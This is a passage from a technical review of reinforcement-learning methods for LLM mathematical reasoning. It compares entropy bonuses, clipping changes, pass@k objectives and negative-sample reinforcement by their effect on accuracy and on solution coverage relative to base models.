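1. Measure the entropy $H_k$ at training step $k$.
2. If $H_k$ is below $\delta$, apply the bonus with coefficient $c_k$. Otherwise apply no bonus.
3. Raise the coefficient by a small fixed amount $s$ if entropy was below the target, and lower it by $s$ if not:

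$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + s & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ c_k - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Jin and colleagues tried entropy targets of 0.2 and 0.37, and the trained models reached 0.197 and 0.309. Entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered as the regularization coefficient grew. The method controls the amount of entropy but not how it is distributed, so some of it may still be noise.

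### Changing the clipping bounds

GRPO's clipping also affects entropy. Chen, Shi and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive advantage** | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| **Negative advantage** | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The upper bound mainly restrains unlikely tokens with positive advantages. With the usual bound of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the bound, because that would require a probability of 1.08. Raising the bound therefore lets unlikely tokens gain more without affecting very likely ones. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this by removing the bounds one at a time. Entropy rose without the upper bound and fell without the lower one.

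Raising only the upper bound, as the ProRL recipe did, is often called Clip-Higher. The permitted band for the probability ratio becomes

$$[\,1-\epsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\; 1+\epsilon_{\mathrm{high}}\,], \qquad \epsilon_{\mathrm{high}} > \epsilon_{\mathrm{low}}$$

When Jin and colleagues raised $\epsilon_{\mathrm{high}}$ from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy ended at 0.54 instead of 0.02. That is higher than before training, which illustrates the method's weakness. It sets no target for entropy, so entropy can drift upwards. The drift was faster with more updates on each batch of answers. With a single update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

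Chen, Shi and colleagues make the bound wider for less likely tokens, for example by setting $\epsilon(p) = c_0 - c_1 p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. In one schedule, they use a wide upper bound early in training to raise entropy, then widen the lower bound in the second half to reduce entropy again.

### Restraining the tokens that drive the collapse

Cui and colleagues traced most of the fall in entropy to a small share of tokens with a very high covariance between probability and advantage. For token $i$ in a batch of $N$ tokens, the contribution is

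$$C_i = \bigl(\ln \pi(y_i) - \overline{\ln \pi}\bigr)\bigl(A_i - \bar A\bigr)$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. It is large for likely tokens with high advantages, and also for unlikely tokens with low ones. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets out the two methods based on it:

- **Clip-Cov** randomly picks a small share $r$ of the tokens from those with covariance in a chosen high range, and removes them from the update:
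$$I_{\mathrm{clip}} \sim \mathrm{Uniform}\bigl(i \mid C_i \in [\omega_{\mathrm{low}}, \omega_{\mathrm{high}}],\ \lfloor rN \rfloor\bigr)$$
- **KL-Cov** ranks tokens by covariance, and adds a KL penalty to those in the top share $q$:
$$I_{\mathrm{KL}} = \{\,i \mid \mathrm{Rank}(C_i) \le qN\,\}$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning for AI agents, used Clip-Cov with a token share of only 0.0002, or two in 10,000. Entropy settled into a slow decline from about 0.73 to 0.64.

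Clip-Cov can still fail badly. In the 7B run by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. The model wrote until it hit the token limit, and the share of answers with a final result in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then almost every rollout was wrong, so most groups gave no gradient, and Clip-Cov rarely had tokens to act on.

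It is also unclear how much the choice of tokens matters. Jin and colleagues removed a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages, without calculating covariance. This gave an average accuracy in mathematics of 44.9%, compared with 45.0% for Clip-Cov, but a lower pass@64, at 73.1% compared with 75.8%.

### Bonuses on selected tokens

Another way to avoid an explosion is to reward entropy only where a choice could change the solution. SIREN, the method that Jiang and colleagues developed, does this in three steps:

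1. At each position, keep only the most likely tokens that together make up a share $p$ of the probability, and calculate the entropy $H'$ over those tokens alone. Irrelevant tokens then earn no bonus.
2. In each answer, keep only the positions with the highest $H'$. These often hold words such as "then" or "once", which can set the direction of the reasoning.
3. Average $H'$ over those positions to get $\bar H$, and penalize its distance from its value at the start of training, $H_a$:

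$$J = J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} - \alpha\,(\bar H - H_a)^2$$

The anchor in step 3 matters most. Without it, entropy rose too high even at a coefficient of 0.0001, and average accuracy fell from 46.1% to 30.6%.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, replace the strict selection of positions with gradual weights. A position gets a higher weight when its two leading tokens are close in probability. They also add a penalty that applies only when the weighted entropy drops below a floor $H_{\mathrm{low}}$:

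$$J = J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \alpha \bar H - \lambda \,\max(0,\, H_{\mathrm{low}} - \bar H)^2$$

### Coverage compared with the base model

Jin and colleagues provide the broadest comparison with a base model. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its trained versions 64 attempts at each problem in five mathematics benchmarks. The last column below converts their percentages into problems and adds them up:

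| Training | Token entropy | Average accuracy | Average pass@64 | Problems solved, out of 872 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | about 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% | 707 |
| GRPO, 4 updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 677 |
| The same with Clip-Higher | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 718 |
| The same with an adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 706 |
| The same with Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 725 |
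| The same with KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 709 |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 732 |

Every trained model has a higher average pass@64 than the base model, but this average gives a benchmark of 30 problems the same weight as one of 500. GRPO with four updates per batch solved 8 more AIME problems than the base model but 38 fewer on the other three benchmarks, a net loss of 30 problems. All four entropy methods reduced or removed that loss, and Clip-Cov produced a net gain of 18.

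Plain GRPO with one update per batch and no entropy method did better still, with a net gain of 25 problems. The loss may therefore come more from repeated updates on the same answers than from low entropy. These are single runs without separate counts of gains and losses, so differences of 10 or 20 problems could be due to chance. A limit of 64 attempts may also be too low to reveal a crossover.

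The gains did not extend to every task. All the training data were mathematical. With Clip-Cov, pass@64 fell from 80.5% to 69.1% on the instruction-following benchmark but rose from 30.2% to 34.6% on the programming benchmark.

A test with 256 attempts was less favourable. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on different data with DAPO, which includes Clip-Higher. Over five mathematics benchmarks, excluding AIME 2024, the trained model gained 45 problems that the base model had not solved and lost 110 that it had. Supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset gained 97 and lost 46. DAPO changes more than the clipping bound, so the result does not isolate the effect of Clip-Higher, but it shows that raising the bound is not enough to protect coverage. Zhou's entropy bonus, described earlier, prevented most but not all of the loss on problems that the base model rarely solved.

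Yu and colleagues sorted correct answers by solution strategy to examine variety more closely. Across all six training algorithms, every trained model for which they could report a figure used a narrower range of strategies than its base model.

### Gains over other training methods

Other reported gains are relative to GRPO or a similar method, so they can show that one training method is better than another but not that it extends the base model's coverage. Jiang and colleagues compared SIREN's pass@k with that of other trained models, using up to 256 attempts. SIREN led on most benchmarks at large $k$ but was slightly behind some of the others on AIME 2024. Chen, Shi and colleagues compared training methods at step 120 on two competition sets. Their schedules were about level with the others at $k = 1$ and ahead at larger $k$, up to 32.

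Some papers instead report majority voting, which counts a problem as solved if the most common of several answers is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.6% on this measure after training with PAEC and 35.5% after GRPO. The gap in ordinary accuracy was smaller, at 32.7% against 30.3%. Majority voting mostly misses rare solutions, because a model that finds the right answer once in 100 attempts on average will fail the vote even though it passes at $k = 100$ most of the time.

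### Why more token entropy need not mean more varied answers

A model's wording can vary while its answer stays the same. If it writes "so x = 4" half the time and "thus x = 4" the other half, the first word has an entropy of 0.69 nats even though the answer is always 4.

Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of variety in 32 answers to each problem. They calculated token entropy as above. For answer entropy, they grouped the responses by final answer, and applied the same formula to the share $f_j$ of responses in each group:

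$$H_{\mathrm{answer}} = -\sum_j f_j \ln f_j$$

If 16 responses give one answer, 8 a second and 8 a third, answer entropy is 1.04. If 30 agree and 2 give another answer, it is 0.23. The results for two models, averaged over mathematics benchmarks, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model of ProRL | 54.5% | 0.44 | 1.30 |
| ProRL | 65.4% | 0.52 | 0.66 |
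| Base model of DAPO-32B | 43.0% | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| DAPO-32B | 61.3% | 0.29 | 0.61 |

In both cases the trained model was less certain about individual tokens but much more consistent in its final answers. Someone who monitored only token entropy would have wrongly concluded that its outputs had become more varied.

Falling answer entropy is not necessarily a loss, because a model that learns to answer correctly will repeat the correct answer. Yu and colleagues separate the possibilities with an exact decomposition of the entropy of complete answers $Y$ to a problem. With $p$ as the success rate,

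$$H(Y) = H(\text{right or wrong}) + p\,H(Y \mid \text{right}) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{wrong})$$

Entropy can fall because the outcome becomes more certain, because the model makes fewer kinds of mistake, or because it loses ways of reaching the right answer. Only the third reduces the variety of correct solutions. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in wrong answers than in right ones in all 12 trained models they compared. A method that preserves total entropy may therefore mostly preserve uncertainty in failed attempts.

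### Training for pass@k directly

The main alternative is to make pass@k itself the training objective, so that variety earns a reward only if it makes at least one success more likely. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive rewards that do this. For $n$ rollouts, $c$ of them correct, rollout $i$ receives

$$r_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k}{n} & \text{if it is correct} \\[2ex] \dfrac{k}{n}\left(1 - \dfrac{\binom{n-1-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}\right) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

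The term in parentheses is the estimated chance that $k-1$ of the other rollouts include a correct one. A wrong rollout is penalized less when the others are likely to succeed anyway. For $n = 8$, the difference in reward between a correct and a wrong rollout is:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.125 | 0 |

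Training for pass@4 therefore concentrates on problems that the model seldom solves, and stops improving those it solves more than half the time. This explains the loss in pass@1, since raising a success rate from 60% to 95% helps a single attempt a great deal but barely changes the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward is zero, so the method still needs an occasional success to learn from.

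Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B with 16 rollouts per problem. They compared training for pass@1, training for pass@8, and pass@1 training with an entropy bonus, choosing the best of several coefficients for the bonus in each case. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16 on held-out problems, in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Model and task | Trained for pass@1 | With entropy bonus | Trained for pass@8 |
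|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.9 / 44.0 | 20.7 / 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 51.2 / 56.8 | 48.5 / 58.2 | 48.6 / 61.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, programming | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.9 / 65.3 | 35.8 / 71.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, programming | 67.4 / 72.8 | 63.9 / 74.3 | 63.6 / 79.3 |

Training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. The entropy bonus lowered pass@1 by about as much but raised pass@16 by only 1.4 to 4.3 points. Switching objectives during training may avoid the drop in pass@1. A model trained for pass@8 until step 1,500 and for pass@1 after that ended with better pass@k at every $k$ above 1 than a model trained for pass@1 throughout, and its pass@1 was no lower.

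The trade-off did not appear on harder problems. Gemma2-9B was trained on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from examples. Ordinary training stalled at a pass@1 of 2.0% and a pass@16 of 8.2%. Training for pass@8 reached 26.7% and 44.5%, while the entropy bonus reached only 4.0% and 8.9%. During pass@8 training, the model solved 84% of the training puzzles at least once, compared with 12% under ordinary training.

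These results suggest that pass@k training is a better way to explore than a plain entropy bonus. They do not show that it extends coverage beyond the base model, because the published comparisons leave out the untrained models and stop at 16 attempts.

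## Giving more weight to wrong answers

The third remedy is to give wrong answers more weight, which teaches a model what to avoid without limiting it to the few correct solutions it happened to sample. In June 2025, Zhu and colleagues tested the extreme version, training on wrong answers alone.

### Two halves of the objective

Let a right answer earn a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. The expected reward on a problem $x$ then has two parts:

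$$J(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_{y\ \text{right}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}_{J_{\mathrm{PSR}}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Bigl(-\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Bigr)}_{J_{\mathrm{NSR}}}$$

Positive-sample reinforcement (PSR) trains only on the first part and raises the probability of right answers. Negative-sample reinforcement (NSR) trains only on the second and lowers the probability of wrong answers.

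If training could use every possible answer, the choice between PSR and NSR would make no difference. The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1, so raising one total lowers the other by the same amount. But a training step uses only a few answers to each problem. PSR raises the probability of the right answers in that sample and lowers the probability of all others, including right answers that were not sampled. NSR lowers the probability of the wrong answers in the sample, and the probability they lose goes to other answers, whether or not the model has sampled them.

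The same difference appears at each token. The model gives every token $v$ a score $z_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities with $\pi_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Raising the score of a token $s$ increases its probability at the rate $\pi_s(1-\pi_s)$, while raising the score of another token $v$ decreases it at the rate $\pi_s\pi_v$. If the model samples $s$ in an answer with reward $R$, training therefore moves the scores in these proportions:

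$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} R\,\pi_s(1-\pi_s) & \text{if } v = s \\ -R\,\pi_s\,\pi_v & \text{if } v \neq s \end{cases}$$

Suppose that three tokens are possible, and that the first leads to a wrong answer while the other two lead to right ones:

| Token | Probability | Score change if training penalizes the first | Score change if training rewards the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (wrong) | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
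| Second (right) | 0.3 | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Third (right) | 0.2 | +0.10 | −0.06 |

The penalty raises the scores of both correct tokens, and it raises the more likely one's score more. The reward raises the second token's score but lowers the third's, although the third is just as correct. If the scores moved by exactly these amounts, the third token's probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.23 after the penalty and fall to 0.19 after the reward.

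Rewarding the third token would change the scores by −0.10, −0.06 and +0.16. Adding these changes to those from rewarding the second token gives exactly the effect of penalizing the first. PSR therefore lowers an alternative's score when the sample leaves it out, and rare solutions are left out most often.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that NSR barely changes tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as ordinary grammar, even when they appear in a wrong answer. The penalty is about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.25 for one with a probability of 0.5. An entropy bonus, by contrast, lowers the probability of likely tokens whether or not they are right. NSR also applies no further penalty on a problem once the model stops getting it wrong.

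However, penalties do not always protect alternatives. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the model samples the second in a wrong answer, the penalty changes their scores by +0.045, −0.0475 and +0.0025. The first token's score rises so much more than the third's that the third token's probability falls slightly, from 0.050 to 0.048. This fits the earlier finding that penalties on unlikely tokens lower entropy.

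### Results on three mathematics benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition-style questions. Each training step used 1,024 problems with 8 rollouts per problem. They then drew 256 answers to each test problem from the 7B model and 64 from the 4B model.

The table below shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent. The last row is a weighted mixture of the two halves, described in the next part.

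| Training | MATH (5,000 problems) | AIME 2025 (30 problems) | AMC23 (40 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| PSR | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| NSR | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

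NSR raised first-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO, although it never directly reinforced a right answer. PSR did slightly better on the first attempt on the two small benchmarks but lost the most at large $k$. On MATH, PSR solved about 285 fewer problems than the base model within 256 attempts. Entropy on the test problems stayed close to the base model's under NSR, dropped quickly under PSR, and fell more gradually under PPO and GRPO.

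At 256 attempts, NSR beat the base model on only one of the three benchmarks, AIME 2025, where it solved 16 of the 30 problems and the base model solved 14. If the models' results differed on only two problems, and each difference was equally likely to favor either model, both would favor NSR one time in four. The models tied on MATH and AMC23. NSR could not have beaten the base model on AMC23, because the base model solved all 40 problems.

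The MATH result is the most informative because the test set is large. NSR's lead over the base model shrank from 12.5 points at $k = 1$ to 1.7 at $k = 8$ and 0.1 at $k = 64$, and there was no difference at $k = 128$ or $k = 256$. NSR therefore kept the number of solvable problems roughly constant, while GRPO reduced it by about 70. But because the lead kept shrinking, NSR could fall behind the base model beyond 256 attempts. Without separate counts of gains and losses, it is also possible that NSR lost some problems and gained others.

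In the comparison with GRPO, the two methods also differed in more than the sign of the reward. GRPO had a small KL penalty and NSR had none. GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every answer is wrong, although *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) proposes a way to use them. Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong answer a fixed reward of −1, so their version of NSR does learn from these groups. Part of NSR's advantage may come from this extra signal on hard problems.

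### Weighted-REINFORCE

Zhu and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps right answers in training but gives them less weight:

$$J_{\mathrm{W}} = \lambda\, J_{\mathrm{PSR}} + J_{\mathrm{NSR}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

They call it Weighted-REINFORCE, after REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method that results when $\lambda = 1$. With a weight of 0.1, ten right answers count as much as one wrong answer, so right answers carry more total weight than wrong ones only on problems the model solves more than about 91% of the time.

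On MATH, Weighted-REINFORCE had the best or joint-best pass@$k$ at every $k$ up to 64, tying with PPO at $k=1$. At 256 attempts, it solved three more problems than the base model on AIME 2025, but one fewer on AMC23 and about ten fewer on MATH. It improved the balance between accuracy and coverage but did not clearly widen coverage.

Later studies used the method as a point of comparison for their own. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested it on mathematics, science questions and programming. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, used six mathematics benchmarks. The figures are average accuracy on a single attempt, in percent:

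| Base model | Tested by | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Tang and colleagues | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Tang and colleagues | 42.5 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Tang and colleagues | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | *ResRL* | 35.9 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | *ResRL* | 53.1 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | *ResRL* | 56.2 | 61.9 |

The method beat GRPO in five of six comparisons, though the margins varied widely. Programming results for Qwen3-4B in *ResRL* were mixed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the variant that gave wrong answers more weight scored 32.8% on average and 52.3% at pass@16, while GRPO scored 39.5% and 55.1%. Both beat the base model, which scored 30.5% and 40.9%.

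Weighted-REINFORCE had little effect on coverage in a direct comparison with a distilled base model. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. At 64 attempts, the trained model scored about the same as its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, 0.8 points higher on MATH-500, and 5.2 points higher on AMC23, a difference of about two problems. GRPO gained slightly more on AMC23, so the extra weight on wrong answers cannot explain that gain.

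### Qwen3-4B and its thinking mode

Zhu and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off to find out which methods could bring out an ability that the model was known to have. The results on the MATH test set were:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, thinking mode on | 94.5 | 97.8 |
| NSR, thinking mode off | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GRPO, thinking mode off | 93.9 | 98.2 |

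NSR and GRPO both outperformed the non-thinking base model at every $k$ tested and almost exactly matched its thinking mode. PSR did not improve the model, and it lowered pass@k considerably on MATH and AMC23. Zhu and colleagues explain that PSR reinforces the currently dominant way of answering, here the short one, and so suppresses the stronger one.

GRPO did as well as NSR here, so the gain did not require training only on wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues write that NSR "refines the model's existing knowledge rather than introducing entirely new behaviors".

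### Why penalties alone become unstable

Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably when they continued NSR for hundreds of steps, but not when they used Weighted-REINFORCE. They suggest that stable training may require some reinforcement of right answers, and that NSR might serve as a warm-up before ordinary RLVR.

Tang and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the base model. They trained three models for 300 steps on right answers only, on wrong answers only, and on both with DAPO:

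| Base model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (pretrained with much mathematics) | Improved | Improved, with pass@32 about level with DAPO | Improved most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (general pretraining) | Reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model began guessing without reasoning | Reward fluctuated and the text became garbled | Improved |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (distilled) | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse | Improved |

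The good results for NSR thus held only for the kind of model on which Zhu and colleagues first reported them. The other two models needed training on both right and wrong answers.

A penalty makes a wrong answer less likely without indicating what the model should write instead. If the model fails a problem on every attempt, a fixed penalty keeps moving probability away from its usual answers, and some of that probability eventually goes to meaningless tokens. Tang and colleagues give this explanation for the garbled text.

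Penalties can also lower the probability of right answers directly, because gradients overlap between answers to one problem just as they do between problems. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents, proves that every sampled answer becomes less likely whenever the gradients point in similar enough directions and those of the wrong answers are sufficiently larger. For example, suppose a right and a wrong answer have advantages of +1 and −1, and their gradients have lengths 1 and 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. The log-probability of the right answer then changes in proportion to $1 - 2.4 = -1.4$, so both answers become less likely, though the wrong one's log-probability falls by more.

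Such similarity is common, because a wrong answer often contains many correct steps before its mistake. Lin, Wang and colleagues designed ResRL to spare those steps. For each problem, the method represents the tokens of right answers by the model's internal activations and finds the main directions in which they vary. It then measures how much of each wrong-answer token's activation lies outside those directions:

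$$R = \frac{1}{d}\,\bigl\|(I - P)\,x\bigr\|^2$$

where $x$ is the token's activation with $d$ components, and $P$ projects it onto the right-answer directions. Tokens with a small $R$ resemble parts of right answers and receive a weaker penalty. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, ResRL reached an average mathematics accuracy of 57.0%, compared with 52.1% for the version without this protection. It also had better pass@k than both that version and the base model at large $k$ on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23, up to 128 attempts. These three sets contain only 100 problems in total.

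Training can also become unstable because systems often generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Tang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers increased this difference, and that heavier penalties increased it further.

In the A3PO paper's experiments, the best balance was much milder than the one in Weighted-REINFORCE. The researchers multiplied the advantages of either right or wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The results depended on the ratio of the two weights, and the validation score was highest when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. A3PO starts by doubling the advantages of unlikely tokens in right answers and of likely tokens in wrong ones, and lowers this factor to 1 over the first 200 steps. It had the highest average accuracy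 on all three base models. The researchers did not compare its coverage with the base models'.

Tang and colleagues also measured "discovery", the share of short token sequences in a rollout that had not appeared before in training. It was highest under NSR and lowest under PSR. Garbled text would also score highly, so a high score does not show that a model has found new ways to solve problems. In settings where most attempts fail, *R³L* (2026) does the opposite of Zhu and colleagues and gives successful answers more weight, to keep failures from destabilizing training.

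### Unfamiliar tasks and models outside the Qwen family

Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models on mathematics and named this as a limitation. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?* (a different group from the Wu and colleagues of the coverage tests), extended the comparison to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. They ran DAPO in full, then with only the right or only the wrong answers, for 300 steps each. Accuracy is in percent:

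| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| DAPO | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| PSR | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| NSR | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |

On mathematics, NSR worked about as well as PSR for both models. On the puzzles, which the base models could hardly solve, NSR produced no gains, while PSR produced large ones. Entropy stayed high under NSR on the puzzles too, so the model's outputs remained varied but did not improve.

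*Mirage or Method?* attributes the difference to how familiar the base model is with the task, measured by its pass@k. When NSR lowers the probability of a mistake, the alternatives that already had a reasonable probability gain most, so NSR works when good answers are among them. If the right answer has a probability of one in a million, removing a common mistake hardly helps it. This explanation fits the puzzle results better than it fits Llama's mathematics results. The paper classes mathematics as unfamiliar to Llama, yet NSR raised Llama's MATH-500 accuracy by 4.4 points, more than PSR did.

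The version of NSR also matters. Early in training on the puzzles, most groups contained only wrong answers. DAPO gets no signal from such groups, so this version of NSR had very little to learn from. The fixed penalty that Zhu and colleagues used would have applied to those groups, though it might have made the model unstable. The results include accuracy on one attempt but not pass@k after training.

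### The two-stage account

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that coverage first shrinks and may later expand within the same run, and that penalties could help training reach the later stage. Their argument starts from the average change in a token's score:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi_v\Bigl[(1-\pi_v)A_v - \sum_{u \neq v}\pi_u A_u\Bigr]$$

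The factor $\pi_v$ means that a rare token changes slowly however good it is. Consider a familiar token with reward 0.5, a rare but better one with reward 1, and a wrong one with reward 0:

| | Familiar token | Rare, better token | Wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early probability | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Early score change | +0.114 | +0.007 | −0.121 |
| Late probability | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Late score change | −0.005 | +0.010 | −0.005 |

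In the early stage, which Yao and colleagues call exploitation, training mainly moves probability from the wrong token to the familiar one. In the late stage, which they call exploration, the familiar token scores slightly below the average reward, so training moves probability from it to the better token. This would explain why short runs narrow a model's range and why longer ones might widen it again.

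The late stage depends on the rare token earning a higher reward than the familiar one, but in most RLVR on mathematics, every right answer earns the same reward. If both right tokens in the example had a reward of 1, the late score changes would be +0.0097 for the familiar token and +0.0002 for the rare one, and the familiar token would remain dominant. Yao and colleagues argue that the probability ratio in the GRPO objective creates differences even between equally rewarded answers, but these differences do not favour better solutions. The account therefore best fits tasks with partial credit. It could also apply to an early reasoning step, where one choice leads to a right answer more often than another.

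To prolong training, Yao and colleagues keep only the rollouts that scored below their group's average, a method they call GRPO-N. Zhu and colleagues give each wrong rollout a fixed penalty of −1, whereas the penalty in GRPO-N depends on how many rollouts in the group are correct. If 1 of 8 is correct, each of the seven wrong ones has an advantage of −0.38. If 7 of 8 are correct, the single wrong one has an advantage of −2.65. The total penalty is the same for both problems, while a fixed penalty puts seven times as much weight on the harder one.

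They used the same MATH training problems as Zhu and colleagues and 256 attempts per test problem. Converted into problems solved, the results are:

| Base model and benchmark | Problems | Base model | GRPO | GRPO-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC 2023 | 40 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 30 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 30 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 500 | 440 | 363 | 361 |
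| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC 2023 | 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 30 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 30 | 11 | 5 | 8 |

For the Qwen model, GRPO-N gained nine problems on the three small competition sets but lost 79 on MATH-500, where it did no better than GRPO. The paper's main text discusses the gains, while the MATH-500 results are in an appendix. The MATH-500 scores are oddly low. GRPO reached only 53.3% on the first attempt, compared with 83.8% in tests by Tang and colleagues, who started from the same base model but used other training data. If the checker rejected correct answers in unexpected formats, the base model's more varied formatting could account for part of its lead.

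The largest gain, six more problems solved on AIME 2025, also needs to be replicated. Dropping the positive advantages did not help consistently. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of single tokens, the ordinary version solved 18 AIME 2025 problems and the version without positive advantages solved 16.

On AMC 2023, GRPO-N kept token entropy at about the base model's level (0.124, compared with 0.118 for the base model), while GRPO roughly halved it. But the entropy of final answers fell almost as much under GRPO-N as under GRPO, from 2.56 to 1.74 with GRPO-N and to 1.67 with GRPO. Yao and colleagues did not test whether much longer training with GRPO-N would lead to the expansion that their account predicts.

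On the Llama model, the base model solved 66 of the 100 competition problems, GRPO 52 and GRPO-N 59, so the penalties prevented about half of the loss. *ReCo* (2026), which reweights GRPO differently to stop probability from concentrating on a few answers, had a similar result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GRPO fell below the base model at pass@64 on all five benchmarks. Reweighting recovered 11.3 points on average, but it beat the base model only on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

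## Training only on hard problems

The fourth remedy changes which problems a model trains on. Training on problems the model already solves does not increase coverage, and it can make rare solutions to other problems even rarer, so leaving out the solved problems should help. But GRPO gets no training signal from a problem if every rollout fails, so a method that trains on unsolved problems needs another source of signal.

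### What counts as hard

Researchers usually call a problem hard if a model fails it on every one of a fixed number of attempts, and that number varies widely. Chen and colleagues (a different group from Chen, Shi and colleagues, who studied clipping) use 8 attempts. *POPE* uses 128. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use 256 for their hardest category. The last column gives the highest success rate that such a run of failures still allows at 95% confidence:

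| Work | Failed attempts | Token limit | Success rate could still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 8 | 3,072 | 31% |
| *POPE* | 128 | 32,000 | 2.3% |
| Cai and colleagues | 256 | Not stated | 1.2% |

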